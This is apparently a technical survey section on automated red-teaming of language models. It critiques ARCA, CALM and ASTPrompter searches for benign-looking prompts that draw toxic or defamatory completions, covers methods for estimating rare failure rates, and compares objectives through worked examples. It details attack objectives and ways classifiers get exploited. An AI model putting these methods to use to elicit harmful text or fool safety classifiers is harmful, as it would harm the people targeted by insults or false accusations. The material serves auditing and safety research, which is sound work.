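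It is less clear that the prompts are harmless. Many of the words after the name come from crime reports or laws about sex. Each is acceptable on its own and has a low toxicity in the table. But several of them together after someone's name already hint at an accusation, and GPT-2 only has to supply the last words. Scoring each token separately makes these pairs look more surprising than they are.

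The accusations also seem to have little to do with the people, since the same two-word accusation follows four different names in the longer list in the appendix. The pairs are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 associates a particular celebrity with a crime, and better evidence that it will complete this kind of phrase about anybody. An auditor could test this by replacing only the celebrity's name with an ordinary one, much as Wallace and colleagues and Subhash and colleagues replaced the group name in the 2019 trigger.

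Jones and colleagues gave two of the celebrity prompts to GPT-3, which produced the same accusations in slightly different words. They count this as evidence that failures carry over to larger models. Two selected examples can't show much, and the result would be expected if the prompts work by hinting, since a better language model should be better at completing a hint.

The printed list of toxic outputs also contains "metal body", "black hole" and the second half of the word "saccharides", none of which is an insult. Some of their tokens presumably had high toxicity values in the table, so replacing the neural classifier made exploitation easier to recognize but did not remove it.

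### From French and German to English

The same method can look for other behaviors. Jones and colleagues searched for French or German prompts that GPT-2 continues in English, since someone who writes in French has little use for an English reply. The objective has the same form as the toxicity score:

φ(x, o) = Σ log F(xᵢ) + Σ log E(oᵢ),

where F(v) and E(v) are the probabilities that the token v is French and English. They come from FastText, a program that recognizes 176 languages. A pair passed if the prompt's tokens had an average French (or German) score above 0.5 and the output's tokens had an average English score above 0.5. Punctuation was unreliable, so the researchers excluded it.

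ARCA found some prompt-output pairs at every length, while AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often here than in the toxicity test, and Jones and colleagues suspect that prompts that switch the language are harder to find.

Many of the successes involve no switch between languages. One French prompt is the single word "pour", which means "for" in French, but GPT-2 continues it with "the water", evidently treating it as the English verb. Another is "dont", a French relative pronoun, which GPT-2 continues with "know what". Other prompts use "tenant", "chef", "latitude" and "affluent", which are words in both languages, and several of the German ones contain "albeit" or "tore".

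In other pairs, the output completes an English word that the prompt begins. After "trop", French for "too much", GPT-2 writes the rest of "tropical", and after the German article "Der" it writes "ived from". Jones and colleagues concede that some prompts are ungrammatical or lack spaces, but still count them as cases where the language changes abruptly. A simpler explanation for these examples is that GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text, continued the prompts as English.

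A language detector applied to the whole phrase "pour the water" would easily recognize it as English. The search could therefore use the table of single tokens, which leaves little room for exploitation, and a classifier that scores whole texts could check the finished pairs. Because the search doesn't optimize that classifier's score, it isn't especially likely to find texts the classifier gets wrong. The same check would probably have removed "black hole" from the list of toxic outputs.

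### Auditing or filtering

A developer with a good φ could also use it as a filter, scoring every output while the model is in use and blocking the bad ones. Jones and colleagues give several reasons to search before deployment instead.

A filter based on φ blocks harmless text that φ scores wrongly, and these errors can mostly affect particular groups of people, as with toxicity classifiers that penalize African-American English. In an audit, a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read it, as long as the search also finds real failures. Filtering is also enough only when the model can output nothing. A model that steers a robot or a car has to give some instruction at every moment, so blocking a bad one isn't enough.

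A filter also makes every reply slower and more expensive, while an audit happens once, before anyone uses the model. The last argument for auditing is that φ may recognize only part of a problem. If it detects crude accusations against celebrities but misses polite ones, a filter lets the polite ones through, but an auditor who reads the crude ones learns that the model makes false accusations and can look for the rest.

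The point about false alarms holds only if the search also finds real failures. Jones and colleagues report that their optimizer returned texts that fooled the neural classifier, and an audit that returns mostly such texts is worthless. A filter scores only the outputs that users happen to trigger, whereas a search selects for the classifier's errors, so a score that is good enough for a filter may be too weak for an audit.

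An audit also produces only a list of prompt-output pairs, so a developer still needs a way to change the model so that similar prompts stop working. A filter, however, covers prompts that nobody tried in advance. Jones and colleagues present their search as an addition to existing methods, and it does complement filtering.

The argument for auditing GPT-2 and GPT-J is simpler. Anyone can download these models and run them without a filter, so what the developer knows about the weights before releasing them matters more than any check on the outputs.

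### CALM: the same kind of pair without the weights

ARCA needs the target model's gradients, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. *CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the target models as closed and searches for non-toxic prompts with toxic outputs by sending prompts and reading replies. It trains a small GPT-2 to write prompts by reinforcement learning, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher, and doesn't edit the output. But its reward depends on both the prompt and the output. It is 1 if the prompt is non-toxic and the sampled output is toxic, and 0 otherwise.

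An output counts as toxic if it contains a word from a fixed list. Zheng and colleagues prefer the list to a neural classifier because, they say, rewording can hide toxic meaning from a neural network. This argument is partly backwards, since rewording gets past a word list even more easily. The list does help against false positives, because a reward-seeking attacker can't raise its score with strange harmless text unless the text contains a listed word.

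Because a yes-or-no reward makes the cold-start problem severe, Zheng and colleagues add a bonus for unusual tokens. With P(v) for how often the current attacker writes the token v, and ρ(v) for how often it has done so over the whole training, the bonus is

B(v) = 1 / √(P(v) · ρ(v)).

A token with both frequencies at 1 percent gets a bonus of 100, and one with both at 0.01 percent gets 10,000. These frequencies are hard to measure directly, so the program estimates the bonus from the errors of two small networks. Each learns to imitate another network with fixed random weights, and its errors are larger for tokens it has rarely seen. One of the two learns throughout training, and the program resets the other after every batch. The bonus is the product of their errors. As in Perez and colleagues' method, a penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting point.

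The targets were GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Dolly-2-7B, an instruction-following model. The two Llama models were probably base versions, since their printed outputs continue the prompt instead of answering it. Each prompt began with the name of a U.S. senator, and the attacker wrote the next few words. CALM outperformed plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity method of Hong and colleagues on all four models. Zheng and colleagues report a margin of over 35 percent on GPT-2 and over 50 percent on Llama-3-8B, but don't make clear whether these are percentage points. On Llama-3-8B, CALM reached a 50 percent success rate after about 10,000 queries and more than 80 percent after about 15,000.

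The curiosity method did worse here than plain reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues blame its novelty reward, which compares whole prompts rather than tokens. In Hong and colleagues' own tests, the curiosity method at least matched plain reinforcement learning. The ranking of these methods therefore seems to depend on the task, the reward or the people running the comparison.

Zheng and colleagues also repeated the task of eliciting senators' names, with a looser test than Jones and colleagues used. An output passes if it contains any name from a set, and the prompt can apparently already contain that name. In the example printed for Llama-3-8B, the prompt starts with the surname that the model then repeats. Plain reinforcement learning also learned this task, and CALM's main advantage was that its results varied less between runs.

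The 80 percent on Llama-3-8B should also be discounted. Zheng and colleagues print one completion for each target as an example of toxic output. In three of the four, the prompt already states that the senator has been convicted, accused or jailed, and the model supplies a sexual crime. The fourth isn't toxic. It mostly describes someone speaking out against sexual harassment, and it presumably counted because it contains a word on the list.

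ARCA edited tokens using gradients and CALM trained a model on yes-or-no rewards, yet both produced prompts that were accusations missing their final words. Such prompts easily satisfy a score that checks words one by one, because the offensive word can always be left for the output.

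## Prompts that could occur in ordinary use

If a natural prompt leads a model to produce an insult, users might run into the same failure, which is why Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions. A nonsensical prompt shows only that a determined user can get the insult, but a tester who wants to know the worst a model can do should count it too. The developers of GPT-2 and GPT-J can't block nonsensical prompts, since the weights are public.

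A nonsensical prompt is weaker evidence than an ordinary one that a model tends towards toxic text. There are so many possible prompts that a good search can find one for many short outputs, polite or rude. ARCA, for example, also found prompts that make a model output the names of senators. A successful search may therefore reflect the strength of the search more than the model's tendencies.

Auditors of ordinary use want prompts that people would write. Attackers sometimes want them too, because unnatural prompts are easy to stop wherever a company runs the model itself. Lee and colleagues note that a simple filter can reject text that is very improbable under a language model.

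### The perplexity term

Jones and colleagues got more readable prompts from ARCA by adding a term for the prompt's own probability. For a prompt of m tokens it is

φ_perp(x) = (1/(m − 1)) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with i running from 2 to m.

They call it a log-perplexity term, but as printed it is the negative of the log-perplexity, which is the right sign for a quantity that the search maximizes. The weight λ_perp was 0, 0.5 or 1 when the target was a fixed comment, and 0, 0.3 or 0.6 in the search for toxic statements about celebrities.

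Suppose the objective gives a weight of 1 to the log-likelihood of the output and 0.5 to the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens after the first. Prompts A and B both have three tokens. In A, the second and third tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, so their average log-probability is −3.5. In B, a string of fragments, the probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the average is −12.7. After weighting, this difference lowers B's score by 4.6 relative to A's, so B scores higher overall only if it makes the output more than 100 times as likely as A does.

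Because the term is an average, it measures fluency per token and is a poor measure of how often a prompt occurs. A fluent twenty-token prompt that averages −3.5 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹ given its first token, while the nonsense in prompt B has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Almost any specific long text is that rare. To know how often users would trigger a failure, an auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all the prompts that trigger it.

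The term also has a problem that ARCA solved for outputs, which is that the gradient can't show whether a token fits the tokens before it. The published pseudocode adds the exact autoregressive term only for output tokens. If the program did the same, the list of 32 candidates could leave out a prompt token that fits its context perfectly.

The other remedy was to fix the start of the prompt. For the toxic comments, Jones and colleagues used either no fixed opening or one of four: "She said", "Did you hear that" and the names of two famous people. The rest of the prompt can still be unnatural. One of the celebrity prompts continues with "luggage Ultra Tru", which GPT-2 completes with "cker bag". The published lists don't show which perplexity weight produced each prompt, so readers can't tell how much the perplexity term helped.

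Jones and colleagues also measured how natural the prompts found without either remedy were. For each prompt length from two to eight tokens, they sampled 100 prompts that lead to two-token toxic comments and computed their log-perplexity under GPT-3. The prompts found on GPT-J had lower log-perplexity than those found on GPT-2 at every length, by 1.8 points on average and by 0.6 to 5.0 points at individual lengths. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.8 points means that GPT-J's prompts had about a sixth of the perplexity.

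They conclude that the prompts become more natural as models grow. Two models are little evidence for a trend, especially since GPT-J also had different training data. The two sets of prompts may also elicit different comments, because each covers only the comments for which the search succeeded.

### ASTPrompter

ARCA runs a new search for every prompt. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead trained an attacker model to write prompts that are effective and probable. They took the idea from adaptive stress testing, in which engineers look for the most likely ways an aircraft system or self-driving car could fail.

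With c for the conversation so far, x for the attacker's text, o for the target's reply and t for the score of the Detoxify classifier, the reward is

R = α · t(o) + ζ · t(x, o) + γ · log p(x | c) / (length of x).

The first term rewards a toxic reply. The second rewards a prompt and reply that are toxic when read together. The third is the average log-probability of the attacker's text under the target model.

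Perez and colleagues had used the size of the reward to update their attacker. Hardy and colleagues use only comparisons between two attempts:

1. The program takes a non-toxic opening from a collection of Reddit conversations.
2. The attacker writes two continuations, and the target replies to each.
3. The program computes R for both and marks the one with the higher reward as preferred.
4. Both conversations go on, and the attacker again writes two continuations in each. Three turns give seven pairs per opening.
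5. With a fixed probability, the program replaces a pair with one made from the web prompts of Gehman and colleagues. It cuts such a prompt at a random token, marks the real second half as preferred and the attacker's own continuation as worse.
6. The attacker trains on the pairs, and the program collects new ones with the updated attacker.

The training method is identity preference optimization, or IPO. Let x⁺ be the preferred text and x⁻ the other one, π the attacker and π₀ the model it started from. The loss is

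(log[π(x⁺)/π(x⁻)] − log[π₀(x⁺)/π₀(x⁻)] − 1/(2β))².

The loss is zero when training has raised the odds of the preferred text by a factor of exp(1/(2β)), which is about 150 for β = 0.1. Raising the odds further increases the loss. This target keeps the attacker close to ordinary language. Direct preference optimization, which Li and colleagues used for their investigator, has no target, so its loss keeps falling as the odds grow.

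The attacker can learn from a comparison even when neither reply is toxic. But the third term then often determines which text is preferred, so the attacker learns mainly to write predictable text.

### Toxicity against probability

In the main experiment, the attacker and the target were both the smallest GPT-2. The comparison used an untrained attacker, an attacker trained only to imitate the web prompts, and messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which people wrote to provoke chatbots. The last two rows of the table show results with one term removed from the reward.

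| Source of the prompts | Log-perplexity of the prompts | Toxic replies | Toxic when prompt and reply are read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.08 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| People provoking chatbots | 4.45 | 4.3% | 11.5% |
| Imitation of the web prompts | 4.05 | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| ASTPrompter | 3.10 | 33.3% | 85.9% |
| Without the probability term | 3.97 | 74.9% | 93.4% |
| Without the term for prompt and reply together | 2.75 | 4.5% | 9.0% |

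ASTPrompter drew toxic replies twelve times as often as the untrained attacker, with prompts almost as probable as the untrained attacker's. Hardy and colleagues report a log-perplexity difference of 0.001 in the text but 0.013 in the table, which is still small. They ran each experiment with a single random seed. Detoxify supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the table doesn't rule out that the attacker learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

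Without the probability term, more than twice as many replies were toxic, but log-perplexity rose by 0.88. Each token was therefore about 2.4 times less likely on average, which makes a twenty-token prompt about 40 million times less likely. Someone testing worst-case behavior would still choose this attacker, whose prompts Hardy and colleagues describe as degenerating into lists of sexual terms and swearwords. For someone interested in what GPT-2 will do without an attack, the drop in likelihood matters more than the higher success rate. The reward penalizes only the average per token, so it greatly understates this drop. Hardy and colleagues suggest studying toxicity weighted by probability in later work.

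Most of the probable prompts were hostile. In at least 52 percent of turns, the prompt and reply together counted as toxic but the reply alone did not, so the toxicity presumably came from the attacker's text. Hardy and colleagues concede that their attackers generally use toxic text to elicit toxic text. The attackers also steered conversations towards politics and sexual content. The prompts resemble those of an unpleasant user. Testing such prompts is legitimate, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 gives toxic replies to polite users.

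Rewarding toxic prompts helped the search. When Hardy and colleagues removed the reward term for the combined toxicity of prompt and reply, the trained attacker barely beat the untrained one, which they attribute to sparse rewards. With the full reward, the attacker found probable prompts that drew toxic replies from GPT-2 a third of the time, so the earlier failure was not evidence that GPT-2 lacks such prompts.

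### Probable for whom?

In the table, messages that people wrote have a higher log-perplexity than GPT-2's own text (4.45 against 3.08), because people choose less predictable words than a language model does. An attacker that keeps its log-perplexity low therefore produces prompts that are more like the model's text than like its users' messages.

With GPT-2-XL as both attacker and target, the mean log-perplexity fell to 1.2, so a typical token had a probability of 29 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in the human messages. The lowest log-perplexity of any ASTPrompter prompt on the small GPT-2 was 0.009, which means a typical token had a probability of about 99 percent, and text that predictable is usually repetitive.

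Hardy and colleagues argue that probable prompts matter because a model could produce them by itself. This argument fits base models well. When GPT-2 writes a long passage, each stretch of text becomes the prompt for the next, so a probable prompt with a toxic continuation can lead it to write toxic text. An auditor studying prompts that people type would need their probability under a model of users' text, and GPT-2 is only a rough substitute for one.

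### Estimating a rate

Even a natural prompt that elicits harmful text shows only that the failure is possible, not how often it happens. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a one-in-a-million failure matters when a model answers billions of queries, since it would happen about a thousand times per billion.

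To estimate a failure rate, an auditor first has to specify a distribution of prompts. The simplest method is to sample prompts from it and count failures, as Perez and colleagues did with their zero-shot questions. But with 65,536 samples, an auditor would almost always see zero failures whether the true rate was one in a million or one in a billion.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested other methods on rates in this range. They estimated the probability that a particular token is the model's most probable next token when the prompt is drawn at random from a stated distribution. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions, such as random English words, Spanish tokens and pieces of Python code. To get the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. They picked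 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

The true rates are uncertain at the bottom of the range. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would appear about four times on average in 4.3 billion prompts, but chance alone could make it two or seven.

### Turning a search into an estimate

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The program draws prompts from a distribution q that favors the rare output, then corrects for having done so:

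rate = the average over x drawn from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · [1 if the model outputs the token, otherwise 0].

Let p be the distribution the auditor cares about. Suppose one kind of prompt triggers the output and occurs once in a billion under p but once in a hundred under q. Among 65,536 draws from q, about 655 trigger it. Each gets a weight of 10⁻⁷, the ratio of the two rates. Dividing the sum of the weights by 65,536 gives 10⁻⁹, the correct rate under p.

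The two methods differ in q. The first raises the probability of each prompt token separately, according to how much it would help elicit the output, as estimated from the gradient. The second adapts GCG, the gradient attack on chat models, into a random walk through prompts, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. The second method did better on the larger models, and the first, which is simpler, did better on the smaller ones.

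Wu and Hilton note that any search for harmful prompts can serve in this way if the program can compute p(x)/q(x). The attackers that Perez and colleagues trained qualify in principle, because a language model gives the exact probability of every prompt it writes. With p for the model the attacker started from, q for the attacker and r(x) for the probability that prompt x draws an offensive reply, there is also a guaranteed lower limit:

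log(average of r(x) over p) ≥ average of log r(x) over q − KL(q ‖ p).

It follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side resembles the Gopher attacker's objective, a reward minus a penalty for drifting.

Suppose the starting model asks about invisibility once in 1,000 questions, and half of those questions draw an offensive reply. An attacker that asks only these questions, in the starting model's proportions, has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. The resulting lower limit on the rate of offensive replies is 0.05 percent, exactly what these questions contribute. The Gopher chatbot's measured rate on zero-shot questions was 3.7 percent, and the limit excludes the rest because the attacker never asks about anything else. A failed search gives a lower limit near zero, which is uninformative because it holds for every model.

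### Estimates that need no example

Importance sampling also returns zero when the search finds no prompt that works, even if such prompts exist. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, so the search would fail. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because all possible hashes are about equally likely.

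Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition, therefore doesn't look for a working prompt.

1. The program runs the model on n ordinary prompts and records the list of numbers (activations) from which the model computes its next-token scores.
2. It splits each list into a part along a direction that favors the rare token and a remainder, chosen so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. It combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 recorded lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
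4. The estimate is the share of these that would make the rare token come out on top.

The calculation is exact only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. A small estimate from this method therefore relies on that assumption and doesn't rule out the output.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling performed best, the decomposition came second, and a simple extrapolation with a bell curve barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. Many estimates were zero, so to score them, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates that replaces a zero with a small positive number. The fit uses the true rates of other tokens, which an auditor wouldn't have.

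Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a score that can handle zeros directly. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. The correction used in the earlier test probably accounts for much of importance sampling's lead there.

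Their own method also works on activations. It samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, keeps the samples closest to producing the rare token, generates similar ones, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time, an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about thirty rounds, since 2⁻³⁰ is about 10⁻⁹. When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition performed best because it tends to overestimate.

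An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer the overestimate, unless they have little time to check false alarms. Neither result carries over directly to toxic text from GPT-2. The prompts in this benchmark are tokens drawn independently, so even the English ones are lists of words rather than sentences. The output is a single token, which Wu and Hilton admit a developer could simply filter.

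### One prompt at a time

Other methods fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's sampled replies are harmful. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and others (2026), who alter a model's activations so that it writes unsafe text more often. They then sample from the altered model and reweight the completions to estimate the original model's rate. This is importance sampling over outputs instead of prompts, and it takes far fewer samples than plain sampling.

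They also describe a forecasting method that Jones and others published in 2025. It estimates the probability that repeated sampling produces the behavior for each query in a test set, then uses extreme value statistics to predict the risk among many more queries. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries leads to the behavior once in a million samples, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries would do so once in 100. The method can therefore predict a harmful reply after release even when none appears in testing, provided that users' queries resemble the test queries.

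When outputs are very short, the probability of a bad one can be computed exactly. Zhao and colleagues did this for two-token outputs from DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, given one short prompt. They called an output bad if it contained a token from a hand-picked list, mostly swearwords. One run of the model gives the probability that the first token is bad. For each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens, another run gives the probability that the second token is bad. The total is the first probability plus the sum of the others, each weighted by the probability of its first token.

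The result is exact for this prompt and this list, and it doesn't depend on a search succeeding. However, the computation required limits the method to very short outputs. At a thousand runs per second, two tokens take under a minute, three take about a month, and four take some 4,000 years.

Zhao and colleagues used the exact probability of a bad output to check a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made bad outputs rarer but then stalled, because the model seldom wrote one and so was seldom corrected. Their method trains a second model to write the outputs the first should avoid. It lowered the probability much further, with almost the same average reward.

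They trained this second model, q, to minimize KL(σ ‖ q), where σ is the distribution of bad outputs. Reinforcement learning usually minimizes the reverse, KL(q ‖ σ). If σ is split evenly between insults and threats and q writes only insults, the reverse divergence is 0.69, while KL(σ ‖ q) is infinite. An attacker that searches for prompts could use the same loss, which would heavily penalize it for every kind of failure it leaves out.

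## The three objectives compared on one formula and one example

Suppose a base model samples an output y after a prompt x, and a classifier gives the output a score r(y) between 0 and 1. The average score is

S(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(y), summed over all possible outputs y of a given length.

There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, too many to sum over, so Perez and colleagues estimated the average from samples. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) still starts from the same average. If every score is 0 or 1, S(x) is the probability that a sample counts as toxic, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

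The formulas for target likelihood and for joint search don't contain S(x), but both can be derived from it by dropping terms.

### A lower bound from a single output

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. For any single output o,

S(x) ≥ p(o | x) · r(o).

Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≥ log r(o) + log p(o | x).

The right-hand side is the joint objective φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x) with φ = log r(o) and λ = 1. A joint search with these settings therefore maximizes a lower bound on the log of the average score. If the auditor fixes o in advance, log r(o) is a constant and the search can only change log p(o | x), which is the likelihood objective for a single target.

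Other weights also give a lower bound, though a looser one than λ = 1. If λ is above 1, the joint objective is no larger than the right-hand side because log p(o | x) is never positive. If λ is below 1, dividing the objective by λ gives log r(o)/λ + log p(o | x), which is also no larger than the right-hand side. This division doesn't change which pair scores highest.

A good prompt-output pair from a joint search thus gives a lower bound on the average score of sampled outputs. If a prompt gives probability 0.5 to an output that scores 0.9, the average score is at least 0.45, whatever else the model might write. The bound applies only to outputs of that length.

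Jones and colleagues (2023) defined φ as a sum of logarithms of token toxicities, so r(o) was the product of those toxicities. They also added the logarithm of h(x), a number between 0 and 1 that represents the harmlessness of the prompt and doesn't depend on the output. With λ = 1, their objective is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of the product of h(x) and the average r(o). It isn't a bound on the average score from a neural classifier.

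The bound is close only when one output supplies most of the average. Suppose one prompt leads to fifty different insults, each with probability 1 percent, and another leads to a single insult with probability 5 percent. Every insult scores 0.9 and all other outputs score 0. The average score is 0.45 for the first prompt and 0.045 for the second. The largest single term is 0.009 for the first prompt and 0.045 for the second, so a joint search selects the second prompt even though its average score is a tenth of the first's.

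This matters more for longer outputs. A two-word insult has few variants, but a model can word a hostile sentence in thousands of ways, each of them improbable. The searches on GPT-2 and GPT-J used outputs of at most seven tokens, so the problem was smaller. Chowdhury and others proposed a bound in 2025 that can be tighter because it averages over outputs from a second model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses this bound as a reward.

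### Averaging over a target set

With several targets, the likelihood objective sums or averages their log-likelihoods. With two targets, a prompt that gives each a probability of 0.02 has an average log-likelihood of −3.91, while a prompt that gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 10⁻⁸ has an average of −9.56. The first prompt scores higher, although the model writes one of the targets 4 percent of the time after the first prompt and 50 percent after the second.

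Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, and a product is small if any factor is small, so the objective is high only when no target is very unlikely. In a list of thirty, making one target 10³⁰ times less likely lowers the average log-probability by 2.3, the same as making all thirty ten times less likely. One sentence with an odd spelling could therefore steer the whole search, so an auditor should check whether any target stays far less likely than the others and consider removing it.

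The averaged objective is still a lower bound on the log of S(x), up to a constant. An ordinary average is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean (the K-th root of the product of K numbers), so for K targets

log S(x) ≥ log K + average of log r(y) + average of log p(y | x), with both averages over the targets.

Only the last average depends on the prompt. If both targets have a probability of 0.02 and a score of 0.9, the bound is 0.036, which equals the two targets' contribution to S(x). If the probabilities are instead 0.5 and 10⁻⁸, the bound is 0.00013, but the targets contribute 0.45.

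A program could instead maximize the log of the summed probabilities, which would favor the prompt with the 50 percent target. But it could then ignore all the other targets. The gradient of this objective weights each target by its share of the total probability, so once one target is ahead, the search mostly raises that target's probability. The averaged objective weights all targets equally.

Optimizing for all the targets was probably an advantage for the 2019 trigger. Wallace and colleagues wanted racist text in general, and a trigger that makes thirty different sentences more likely has to rely on something they share. If making any one sentence likely had been enough, the search might have found a prompt that worked only for the easiest one.

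### Four prompts and six outputs

An invented example shows how the choice of objective changes the result. The model can write only six outputs, and two of them, t1 and t2, are in the auditor's target set.

| Output | Description | Classifier's score | Word-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | toxic, in the target set | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| t2 | toxic, in the target set | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| v | profane, not in the target set | 0.9 | 0.9 |
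| u | an insult in harmless words, not in the target set | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| g | gibberish that fools the classifier | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| b | benign | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The search has four prompts to choose from.

- Prompt A gives t1 and t2 a probability of 0.02 each and u a probability of 0.01.
- Prompt B gives t1 and t2 a probability of 0.0001 each and u a probability of 0.30.
- Prompt C gives t1 and t2 a probability of 0.0001 each and g a probability of 0.60.
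- Prompt D gives t1 and t2 a probability of 0.0001 each and v a probability of 0.50.

The rest of the probability goes to b in each case. The next table gives the value of each objective, with the highest in bold. The joint score is log w(o) + log p(o | x) for the best output o, where w is the word-level score. The last two columns show what a reader would find.

| Prompt | Average log-likelihood of t1 and t2 | Average classifier score | Joint score | Toxic samples | Greedy completion |
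|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **−3.91** | 0.055 | −4.02 | 5% | benign |
| B | −9.21 | 0.277 | −4.20 | 30% | benign |
| C | −9.21 | **0.598** | −4.42 | 0.02% | gibberish |
| D | −9.21 | 0.455 | **−0.80** | 50% | profane |

Maximizing the likelihood of the targets leads to A, where only 5 percent of the samples are toxic. B and D elicit far more toxic text, but that text isn't among the targets. Adding u to the targets wouldn't make the search choose B, because t1 and t2 would still be very unlikely after B. The average log-likelihood of the three targets is −4.14 for A and −6.54 for B. If the search maximized the log of the summed probabilities instead, adding u would make B the best prompt, with a summed probability of 0.3002 compared with 0.05 for A.

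Maximizing the average classifier score selects C, even though C elicits almost no toxic text, because the classifier wrongly gives high scores to one kind of gibberish. The reward that Perez and colleagues used for the Gopher chatbot, −log(1 − r), would favor C even more. The average reward is 2.77 for C and 1.16 for D, so C's lead over D grows from about 30 percent to about 140 percent.

The joint search finds D, the prompt with the most toxic samples, because of the word-level score, not because it searches over the output. A joint search with φ = log r, using the classifier's scores, would give −0.52 for C and −0.80 for D and would choose C. A program that sampled outputs and averaged their word-level scores would choose D, with 0.451 against less than 0.04 for the others.

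The best classifier-based joint score, converted back from logarithms, is a lower bound on the average score. The bound is close for C, where the best single term is 0.594 and the average is 0.598. It is looser for A, where the best term is 0.018 and the average is 0.055, because three toxic outputs share the probability.

### Why no search finds prompt B

None of the objectives is highest at B, although three in ten of B's samples are insults. The target set doesn't contain the insult, the classifier's error on gibberish puts C ahead, and the word-level score is low for an insult made of ordinary words. Even with the classifier's error corrected, its objective would rank D first and B second.

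If D didn't exist, the joint search would find nothing. Jones and colleagues accept a pair only if the model produces the output under greedy decoding. A would have the highest joint score, but its greedy completion is benign, and so is B's. C's greedy completion is gibberish with a word-level score of 0.02, below the toxicity they require. An auditor who took the failed search as evidence of safety would release a model that insults people in 30 percent of its samples after prompt B.

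Greedy decoding hides B because u has a probability of 0.30 and b about 0.70. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) reports the same problem in models trained to forget information or avoid toxic text. The training seemed to have worked in greedy completions, but plain sampling recovered most of what it was supposed to remove.

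Sampling reveals B quickly, because ten samples contain at least one insult 97 percent of the time. Scholten and colleagues use the number of bad samples and a standard confidence interval for proportions to compute an upper limit on the probability of a bad output. If none of 100 samples is toxic, the true rate is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If 30 are toxic, the limit is about 38 percent. The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so someone still has to find the prompts that produce bad outputs.

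The decoding settings also matter, as the case where each output is a single token shows. At a temperature of 0.1, B's probability of an insult drops from 30 percent to about 0.02 percent, so three completions sampled at that setting would almost certainly not include one. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 leaves B nearly unchanged but removes every toxic output from A, because b alone has a probability of 0.95.

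A search can use sampling to look for prompts like B. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that most searches on safety-trained models try to raise the average harm or change the greedy completion, then test only one completion at the end. They instead draw many completions, either from the final prompt or from prompts tried during the search. In the example, this method would produce u as soon as it tried B, but it would still need a classifier or a reader to recognize the insult.

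Beyer and colleagues also tried maximizing the entropy of the model's first token, so that sampling gives a wide range of outputs. This objective needs neither target sentences nor a classifier. If each output in the example is a single token, the entropies are 0.25 for A, 0.61 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.70 for D. Entropy doesn't measure toxicity, so a prompt that made two friendly replies equally likely would score about as high as D.

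Another option is to collect many prompts instead of only the best one. An attacker that sampled the four prompts in proportion to their average classifier scores would write B 20 percent of the time, C 43 percent and D 33 percent. Lee and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to sample in proportion to a reward, but their reward rises much more steeply with the classifier score. With their settings, C would be more than a million times as likely as B if the prompts were equally fluent.

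### The gradient of the average score

The policy-gradient identity lets a search raise S(x) without a target sentence or a gradient from the classifier. Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the prompt token embeddings, and r(y) depends only on the output.

1. The scores don't change with the prompt, so ∇S(x) = Σ r(y) · ∇p(y | x).
2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x).
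3. Putting this into the sum gives ∇S(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log p(y | x).

The last sum is an average over the model's own samples:

∇S(x) = the average of r(y) · ∇log p(y | x), with y sampled from p(y | x).

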